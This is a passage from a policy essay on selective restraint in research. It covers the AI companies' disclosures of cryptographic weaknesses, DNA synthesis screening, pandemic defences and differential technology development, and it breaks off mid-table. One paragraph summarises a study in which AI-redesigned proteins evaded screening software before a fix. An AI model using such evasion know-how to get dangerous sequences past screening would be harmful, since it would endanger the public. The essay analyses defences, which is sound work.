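The same search also helped defenders. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices using quantum computers. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG takes this as meaningful evidence that those systems are safe. It asks AI companies to keep reporting which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them, because nobody would learn this if they published only their successes.

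### The weaknesses nobody has described

A second set of discoveries is more worrying, and the public knows much less about it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials from CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks.

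On 2 December the NSA and two other American cyber authorities announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The authorities saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards at once, and to remove several methods that many websites, software companies and cryptocurrencies use. Its guidance did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods.

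Many people understandably took this to be about the lattice results, which Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI corrected this in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

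Withholding the details also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, shares in security companies soared, and a US official reassured people that their bank accounts were safe and that they need not hoard food. Specialists nevertheless agreed, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still change over quickly.

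### A defence waiting to be installed

The post-quantum standards were more than two years old by then, so defenders only had to adopt them, and they hurried because of the discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own changeovers up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems due earlier. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the government's call.

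This shows that the three rates affect one another. People install defences faster when somebody has shown them the danger. A general slowdown that stopped AI research in the spring would have prevented these discoveries, but both companies would probably have kept to their old timetables. The weaknesses would still have been there for anyone who kept looking.

Meeting a deadline is also much harder than announcing one. The NSA's advice begins with a basic step, listing where an organisation uses public-key cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, who expects the greatest trouble in critical infrastructure, where operators may lack the money and staff to keep up. Hickman's company profits from such warnings, but his point is hard to dispute, because some equipment cannot take the new algorithms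 and will need replacing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some machines on sale today may be impossible to secure later. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

The rest of the American government has more time. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June required the most important systems to change their method of agreeing on keys by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031, and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. Otto, however, describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. Google had already set itself a target of 2029.

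Rushing also has risks, because the new standards have had less time under attack than the old ones. CIRG still recommends carrying on, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. To limit the damage if a new standard fails, it encourages *hybrids*, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It also wants designers to make each scheme easy to replace, and standards bodies to approve a wider range of alternatives, even if this reduces efficiency. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but advised most users to take a measured approach.

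### Messages that somebody has already recorded

New encryption protects only what people send after they install it. Anyone who can tap a cable can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and wait for a way to read it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing so. Adversaries who have recorded both the exchange in which two computers agreed on a key and the messages that followed will be able to read those messages if they break the old method of agreeing on keys, however good its replacement is.

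Suppose some data must stay secret for x years, changing the encryption will take y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption z years from now. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret. A clinic that sends medical records in 2026 may need to keep them private for thirty years. If it changes its encryption in 2027 and somebody breaks the old encryption in 2036, the records it sent in 2026 will be exposed for the last twenty of those thirty years.

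Digital signatures are easier to protect. A forged signature on a software update works only while computers still accept the old signature scheme, so replacing that scheme in time removes most of the danger. This may be why the June order gave agencies an extra year for signatures.

Recorded messages, like downloaded model weights, cannot be recalled. Defences installed later will not protect these messages, so only slower discovery can still help, because old secrets lose some of their value with each year that passes without a working attack. This is an argument for restraint in code-breaking research, but it works only if the people who hold the recordings are also restrained.

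### The request to pause, and Goldwasser's objection

According to VandeHei, the administration asked the AI companies to pause this line of work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said that Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, and OpenAI had also paused.

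The NSA is now considering lasting rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries the same Reuters story, which reports that the agency may require security clearances and limit what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. According to Faisal's summary, the agency would also get a first look at significant findings.

Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The worry is reasonable, because completing an attack creates something that can be stolen, and the AI companies are responsible for their own security. A leaked method would be as hard to withdraw as any other written knowledge.

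Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of this. She welcomes coordination between the AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and wants careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she opposes slowing discovery itself. People have reason to trust a cryptographic system only when many capable attackers have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary from making them.

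Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in more cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on that. The argument is strongest for the new standards. The whole internet is about to rely on them, and if structured lattices have a serious flaw, it would be far better to learn of it before the changeover than ten years afterwards. The argument is weaker for old systems that everybody has already agreed to replace. Defenders already know these systems are weak, so finding an easier way to break them adds a good deal of danger and little protection, though it would still help defenders by showing how urgent the replacement is.

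Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser with approval in their joint statement, and described looking for weaknesses early as best practice because it gives defenders time to act. The statement did not mention a pause. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had already stopped much of this work when they endorsed an argument against stopping it. The pause and the endorsement are compatible if the companies regard the pause as brief, or agreed to it without being convinced.

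A first look would help the NSA warn defenders, but the agency also breaks foreign codes, and for a time it would know of weaknesses that others did not.

How much such a pause achieves depends on how far behind everyone else is, which outsiders do not know. If rivals trail in mathematics by about as much as open-weight models trail in cyber skills, stopping would gain roughly four to ten months. That would be about enough time for the two companies' own changeover, due by mid-2027, but not for most of the federal timetable, parts of which run to 2035.

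## Which protections against engineered pandemics would a slowdown hold up?

The companies replacing their old encryption had finished standards to install, but protection against an engineered pandemic is less complete. Some protections work today and lack only money or a law, some need a few more years of engineering, and some depend on biology that nobody yet understands.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, set out these protections roughly in the order an attacker would meet them. He wanted governments to delay attackers by keeping dangerous information and DNA away from them, detect any new outbreak early, and defend people by preventing infection. He estimated that about 30,000 people had the skills to assemble the easiest viruses from published instructions. He got that figure by counting doctorates, and the evidence on tacit knowledge suggests that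 many of those people would struggle with the lab work. He also wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus likely to start a new pandemic, and he feared that well-meaning researchers would find one and publish its genome.

### Screening DNA orders

A virus is genetic code in a protein shell, and companies make genetic code to order. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

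IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares screening DNA orders with more than 200 other ways to obstruct an attacker, such as controlling sales of pipettes or safety cabinets. None looked as promising. Almost every route to an engineered virus requires synthetic DNA, and an order for DNA, unlike one for pipettes, gives some idea of what the buyer intends. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length pieces of DNA, and about 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

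IFP's target for 2030 is that more than 80 per cent of synthetic DNA companies screen their orders, and that 90 per cent of companies recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Even if the other 80 per cent are screened, the share of companies that screen could be much lower, because a few large companies can account for most orders. An attacker needs only one small company that doesn't screen.

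A rough calculation shows why it matters that companies report suspicious customers to the police as well as turning them away. Suppose that an attacker picks a company at random, that companies with screening catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that after half of all refusals the attacker is arrested or gives up, and otherwise tries again. If 30 per cent of companies screen, the attacker eventually succeeds 84 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent screen, the figure is 44 per cent. With 80 per cent still screening, it falls to 30 per cent if nine refusals in ten end the attempt.

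IFP's own model gives a more optimistic result because it includes people who are deterred from ordering because they can't tell which companies screen. In the model, patchy screening brings little benefit, but the benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. IFP compares this deterrent effect to that of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison is a little too favourable to screening, because a city can tolerate the remaining thefts, whereas a single successful release of a pandemic virus could be a catastrophe.

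Cost is a weak reason not to screen orders. Free software can check sequences, and IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. But screening benefits the public rather than the company that does it, and a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. IFP therefore thinks voluntary screening will never be enough and that a legal requirement is the first step.

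The United States has taken part of that step. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and report suspicious ones. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Approved machines must refuse any job that government-tested software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

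The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories. NTI, a security group, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier in the American market, and bills to do so are before both chambers.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, specialists welcomed the policy but saw gaps. Esvelt thought it would make misuse harder, but regretted that it leaves out the shortest pieces of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that some ways of altering a pathogen don't begin with synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure whether NIST would get the money for all the testing the policy requires of it.

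Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that American rules may spread because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP found a German company that had already adopted better screening for this reason.

A general slowdown would do little harm to this kind of protection and might even help it. Progress in DNA synthesis makes screening harder, because cheaper DNA reduces the profits companies use to fund it and benchtop machines are becoming able to make longer sequences. If synthesis stopped improving, regulators could catch up.

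### Can AI get around the screening?

Screening software looks largely for resemblance to known threats, so it may miss a dangerous protein that has been redesigned. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that the software could not reliably detect proteins redesigned with freely available AI tools. The researchers worked with DNA suppliers on a fix that greatly improved detection.

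After the repair, the software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon's report on the study for an engineering news site. These sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked. IFP says that a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way and made by researchers, did not reliably keep their function. It therefore considers AI-enabled evasion less urgent than the problem of companies that don't screen at all, though it expects the margin of safety to shrink.

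The design tools were already public when the team began, so a halt to AI research in biology just before the study would have left attackers with the tools and suppliers with the faulty software. A halt several years earlier might have prevented the problem.

The next improvement does need better AI. An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre describes predicting which newly invented proteins would be dangerous as a major challenge. The software would have to infer what a protein does, even if the protein resembles nothing on a list of known threats. Models trained on biological data are more relevant to this than larger chatbots, so a pause on general-purpose frontier models would delay this work less than one that also covered biological models.

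### Spotting an outbreak early

Ordinary laboratory tests detect a particular pathogen, so each new pathogen requires a new test. Esvelt proposed *untargeted sequencing*, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as airport sewage. A computer then searches for fragments whose share keeps growing exponentially from one sample to the next, as the genetic material of any spreading virus must at first. The method could reveal even an infection like HIV, which can spread for years before people fall ill.

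Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow fast. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that untargeted monitoring of all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic global system for air travellers might cost tens of millions.

Most monitoring is still targeted. Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026) reports that Swiss scientists already test wastewater for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus, and want to flag unknown threats next. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* reports that hospital doctors use untargeted sequencing on a small scale, for instance to find the cause of fever in travellers returning to Britain.

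The United States has gone further with wastewater. In spring 2026 SecureBio Detection, part of a group that Esvelt co-founded, reported that the American network it works with had produced 1.3 trillion *reads*, or short stretches of genetic sequence. That was more than half of all the untargeted wastewater data in the main public archive. These figures measure how much sequencing was done and don't show that the network would catch a new virus in time.

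*Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a test of air sampling in crowded parts of the airports between October 2023 and August 2024. Researchers detected the COVID-19 virus in 98.3 per cent of samples and influenza A in 17.2 per cent. The influenza results correlated closely with national figures from clinics (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely with wastewater from aircraft (0.48). The COVID-19 results did not correlate significantly with the other sources, perhaps because a yes-or-no test can show little change when a virus is nearly always present. Sequencing found 30 species of virus, but the laboratory had first enriched the samples for chosen viruses, so the result gives little indication of how well the method would find an unknown one.

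The main scientific difficulty is that other microbes in sewage obscure the viruses. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, explains that the extent of this interference can affect success more than whose sewage a laboratory tests. Enriching a sample for known viruses makes detection cheaper and more sensitive, but may make the laboratory less likely to notice an unexpected one. Public-health officials also do not know exactly how wastewater signals relate to the number of people infected. The Brown University Pandemic Center notes that few studies have rigorously examined whether the monitoring is worth its cost.

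Governments could expand these networks with today's machines during a general slowdown. But they would miss out on further drops in the price of sequencing, which makes up most of the cost, and on better ways of separating viruses from everything else. Neither the expansion nor these improvements depend much on frontier AI.

### Respirators, clean air and ultraviolet light

Esvelt put more faith in preventing infection than in medicine, because a filter works whether or not anyone has seen the virus before. The effect on an outbreak depends on R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. If R₀ is its value without protection, and two measures block fractions a and b of transmission independently, then

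R = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a virus has an R₀ of 3, cleaner air blocks half of transmission and respirators block 40 per cent of what remains, R falls to 0.9. An outbreak that began with 1,000 infected people would then end after about 10,000 infections in all. Releasing the virus in more places would raise the starting number but leave R unchanged. The same measures would fail against a virus as contagious as measles, whose R₀ is around 15, because R would still be about 4.5. Stopping such a virus means blocking more than 93 per cent of transmission, which would be hard because people infect one another at home, where few would wear a respirator.

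Esvelt had in mind a powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump blows filtered air into a mask. He calculated that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might breathe in up to 10,000 infectious units, and that a good powered respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six. Germicidal lights inside the respirator could inactivate the rest. He wanted a version comfortable enough to wear through a working day, and believed that making one required no fundamental advance.

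The people who need respirators most are those who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going, roughly a tenth of the American population. Esvelt estimated that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. But nobody had yet developed a cost-effective respirator of this kind. He urged governments to support the work and said they might be the only ones able to buy enough respirators.

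Ventilation and filtration protect people who take no precautions themselves. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne virus is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so tripling the supply cuts the concentration to about a third. Aircraft change their air more than 20 times an hour with the ventilation running. The technology is old, but bringing buildings up to that rate is expensive and often noisy.

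*Far-ultraviolet light* has wavelengths between about 200 and 230 nanometres. It kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely gets through the outermost layer of skin or the film of tears over the eye. According to Esvelt, every 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of the pathogens.

In 2022 the usefulness of the lamps depended heavily on which recommended exposure limit they followed. An American body allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin. A lamp that spread that dose over eight hours would take one to two minutes to remove 90 per cent of the pathogens. An international body allowed only 23 millijoules, which would raise the time to 20 to 40 minutes. Esvelt's main claim, that lamps could do this in seconds, is based on a dose about 60 times the American limit. He thought future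 studies might show that dose to be safe. If they did not, he suggested, lamps could switch to full strength only when people were talking or coughing.

The lamps therefore needed more safety research, then a change in the limits. They also needed LEDs at least 50 times as efficient as those available, to bring down the price. Nobody had yet measured how well the lamps stop people from infecting each other, as opposed to killing viruses in a test chamber. Esvelt proposed a direct trial in which an organisation installs lamps at all of its many sites, switches on a randomly chosen half, and counts infections for a year. A general slowdown that began then would have delayed almost all of this work, while an AI pause would have delayed very little of it.

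### Vaccines and drugs

Medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) usually have to be developed for each new threat. By 2022, scientists could design a vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus's genome. Testing, manufacturing and delivering it take much longer. The American and G7 plans aimed for a vaccine within 100 days. But 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. A virus released in several places at once would spread even faster.

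More capable AI would therefore help less than one might expect. If it cut the design stage from a day to a minute, a 100-day vaccine would still take 99 days. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's ability to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. AI could matter more where nobody knows what to design, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine. It could also help with a broad vaccine against a whole family of viruses, which would be valuable because it could be stockpiled before an attack. But even with AI speeding up research, IFP expects countermeasures to take years to develop and deploy. Even during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

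Esvelt had another reason not to rely on medicine alone. A capable attacker could alter a virus to resist a widely known vaccine or drug, but would find it much harder to design one that passes through a good filter. He still wanted countries to build vaccine factories and prepare trials in advance.

The following table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of pause would hold up. The entries for respirators, clean air and far-ultraviolet light reflect the situation in 2022.

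| Protection | Works against an unfamiliar airborne agent? | Main obstacle | Cost of a general slowdown | Cost of a pause on frontier AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Partly, if the sequence resembles a known danger | Law and enforcement | Low, and slower progress in synthesis may help | Low now, higher if AI-designed threats improve |
| Untargeted sequencing | Yes | Money and weak signals | Moderate | Low |
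| Powered respirators | Yes | Developing a comfortable, affordable design, then buying enough | Low for stockpiling existing models, moderate for better designs | Very low |
| Ventilation and filtration | Yes | Cost of installation | Very low | Very low |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Yes | Safety evidence, exposure limits and inefficient LEDs | High | Very low |
| Vaccines, drugs and specific tests | Usually not until somebody renews them | Trials, manufacturing, delivery and some unsolved biology | High | Low to moderate |

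A strict general slowdown would forbid even a new vaccine during an outbreak. No government would obey such a rule for long, so the main loss would be work needed before an outbreak, such as developing broad vaccines and testing germicidal lamps. An emergency exception would come too late to make up for the delay.

### Defence can stall without a pause

The argument against a general slowdown assumes that defences would otherwise keep improving. Recent American policy shows that they may not.

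On 5 August 2025 HHS, the US health department, began winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for emergency medical research. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making a piece of a virus, so manufacturers can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions and keep much of the production process. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not change other uses of mRNA, but said it would start no new mRNA projects at BARDA.

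Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said his department was winding down mRNA vaccine development because the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." He said the money would go to safer and broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and the department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025) reports that scientists considered the claim that mRNA vaccines are ineffective unsubstantiated, and cites CNN on the evidence that they protect against severe illness and death from COVID-19.

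The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a vaccine can fail to stop infection and still keep people out of hospital. Broader vaccines are a sensible goal, and Esvelt wanted them too. But none of this is a good reason to give up a method whose main attraction in an emergency is speed. Whole-virus vaccines generally take longer because manufacturers have to grow the virus first.

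In early 2026 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main American funder of research on infections, also appeared to be turning away from biodefence. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* summarises a *Nature* report based on emails and accounts from four anonymous employees, who expected the institute to give lower priority to biodefence, pandemic preparedness and HIV. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget went to dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and radiation and chemical threats.

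In a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, the leadership said it aimed to tackle "the most impactful infectious diseases that Americans currently face" and to support basic research on immunity and allergy. The focus on current diseases is reasonable, because they harm people every year and a pandemic may not come for decades. Basic immunology may also help with future vaccines. But private companies have little reason to prepare for a disease that doesn't exist yet, so they are unlikely to replace the lost public money. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, told *Nature* that ceasing to care about these threats "just makes us less prepared."

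The November policy on DNA screening came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it, although industry broadly supported screening and the software already existed.

These cases make a general slowdown look less harmful, because some of the progress it would block might not have happened even without it. They also show that exempting biodefence from a pause would achieve little if governments then declined to fund it.

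### Is attack much cheaper than defence?

Many people who worry about engineered pandemics think the attacker has an overwhelming advantage. In the Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt warns that many people may become able to cause pandemics, while everyone else will be able to do little about it.

The price of materials seems to support this. IFP reports that scientists spent $300,000 in 2002 to synthesise the poliovirus genome, and that the same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000. Stockpiling respirators for a seventh of Americans, about 49 million people, would cost up to $15 billion at Esvelt's price of $300 each. On these figures, this defence would cost about 15 million times as much as the genetic material for an attack.

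That ratio is misleading, though. The $1,000 leaves out the cost of the laboratory, the training and the failed attempts, and these obstacles have defeated groups with more money than a lone attacker. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Poliovirus is also a poor example of a pandemic weapon, because so many people are vaccinated against it.

Whatever an attacker spends, a society only has to decide whether a protection is worth more than it costs. IFP cites a British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory DNA screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. Such estimates depend on guesses about how often attacks would happen, but screening costs so little that it could still be worthwhile even if those guesses were far off.

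The case for far-ultraviolet light was less clear at 2022 prices. Esvelt put the annual cost of existing lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 per 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if each has 10 square metres. He estimated that common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker a year. The lamps would therefore have had to prevent at least half of those losses, and perhaps all of them, to pay for themselves before counting any benefit in a pandemic. Cheap LEDs would give employers a reason to install lamps without a government programme.

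Cost also depends on how many threats a defence covers. An attacker with ten different viruses might force defenders to develop ten vaccines, but the same filters and lamps would work against all ten. Esvelt relied on this in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, where he concluded that civilisation could become "virtually immune" to catastrophic misuse of biology. He was much less hopeful in the interview because he made different assumptions about what people would build.

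The attacker's advantage is therefore largest when defenders rely on medicines, such as vaccines, that they have to develop anew for each threat, and smaller when they can stop suspicious orders or clean the air in advance. Attackers still choose when and where to strike, and poor countries may be unable to afford protections that rich ones install. A general slowdown that began before far-ultraviolet light was cheap and proven would leave much of the world relying on vaccines.

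## Can research be sorted into defensive and dangerous work?

Filters, germicidal lamps and DNA screening are clearly defensive. Many other projects are harder to classify, and selective restraint requires someone to decide, before seeing the results, which of them may continue.

### Changing the order of arrival

*Differential technology development* means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that bans alone would be enough. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may work well enough despite some violations, but a single breach of a ban on destructive, self-copying machines could be fatal.

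*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments, companies and charities that fund research look at how technologies affect one another, then delay those that raise a risk and speed up those that lower it. The paper describes this as one way to find possible policies, which governments would still have to judge on wider grounds.

Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on their paper, describes three kinds of protective technology. *Safety technologies* modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, reduces the emissions of a coal power station, and coded locks on nuclear weapons make unauthorised use harder. *Defensive technologies* leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does, as seat belts and airbags do. *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less risk,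 as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The order of inventions can matter even if people eventually invent everything. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented huge pandemics in the Americas. That assumes people with the vaccines would have shared them.

### When can anyone change the order?

Sandbrink and colleagues name two requirements, that people can foresee what a technology will do and that they can influence when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

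Sandberg's survey of past bans shows that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, and when many people want it. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to copy and carry.

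None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective, and he puts more hope in speeding up protections. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom's early account was too dismissive of bans. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. The comparison works well for dangers that grow with the number of people who have a technology, but less well for a pathogen that could start a pandemic from one release.

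Solar power is Sandberg's best example of deliberate acceleration. Governments and companies kept investing while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, the price falls to about 11 per cent of its original level. A mass-produced defence, such as a germicidal lamp, might follow a similar path, but a vaccine trial can't, because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill.

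Acceleration has another advantage when many people act independently. Suppose twenty laboratories could each carry out a harmful project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Independence helps when the project is a protection. If each of twenty funders has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the value of a new defence, the chance that at least one will pay for it is also 64 per cent. Real laboratories and funders influence one another, so both figures are probably too high.

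The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) found that the approach can still be useful after a dangerous technology has spread. But safety technologies often work badly when people add them late. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but military resentment delayed their use for many years.

### Building more, restricting less

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to rely on acceleration as far as possible. Fortune (2023) reported on his 10,000-word essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, and returned to it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to central authorities, such as indoor air filtering, open-source vaccines,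 secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

Buterin gives two reasons for not slowing technology in general. Growth has done people an enormous amount of good, so delaying it does harm. Restraint is also unstable, because whoever cheats most convincingly gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, as it has in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but thinks it "cannot work forever."

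Whether surveillance counts as a defence depends partly on how much one worries about power. In 2002, Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth promoting because it could help enforce rules against dangerous work. Nielsen, however, expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Buterin would reject a system that protected everyone from terrorists by letting one government watch everybody, because the government could become the threat.

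The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin largely accepts this. He would start with legal liability for harm. Owners of equipment that an AI system hacks into would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

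He regards both measures as temporary, since laptops will probably be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do now. Restraint therefore gains time, but that time is of little use unless somebody is building defences, so defensive acceleration and selective restraint are closer than their supporters sometimes suggest.

Restraint can be useful even if it covers only some of the dangerous technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that an extra year of delay to AI might reduce total risk even if nobody could delay nanotechnology or synthetic biology. But it advises against delaying for centuries, because the benefit of another year of safety research would eventually be smaller than that year's risk of someone inventing one of the other technologies.

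### Five ways to sort a project

An official who has to decide whether a project may continue during a pause could apply five tests.

*Purpose* is the most familiar test. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The quantity limit makes this test more useful because a country can explain a few vials of anthrax as material for testing a vaccine but would struggle to explain several tonnes. However, the ban's wording covers agents, weapons and equipment but does not mention knowledge, and a scientist who sincerely wants to prevent a pandemic can still publish instructions for starting one.

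*Properties of the result* are harder to disguise. The official looks at what anyone could do with the finished virus, method or model. An experiment designed to make a virus spread more easily between mammals is obviously dangerous, whatever the scientist intends.

*Inputs* include dangerous pathogens, sensitive data and large amounts of computing power. They are often easy to check before work starts, but a threshold based on them can quickly go out of date. California's SB-1047, a proposed AI law, would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin defended the bill against some critics, but later pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, which was close to the best at the time, for about $6 million.

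*Access* concerns who will be able to use the result. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom judged advances that help attack and defence equally to be useful if responsible countries made them first. This condition is hard to apply because most governments consider themselves responsible.

*Reversibility* is whether people can undo a step if it goes badly. An official can often judge this without knowing exactly what the harm would be. For instance, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, whether the model turns out to be dangerous or harmless.

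The table applies the tests to four kinds of project. AI interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A biological design model is an AI system that proposes new proteins or genetic sequences. The entries are rough judgements, and a particular project could differ.

| Test | Pathogen surveillance | Laboratory study of possible threats | AI interpretability research | Publishing a biological design model's weights |
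|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Early warning | Preparing defences | Understanding and monitoring AI | Usually medicine or basic science |
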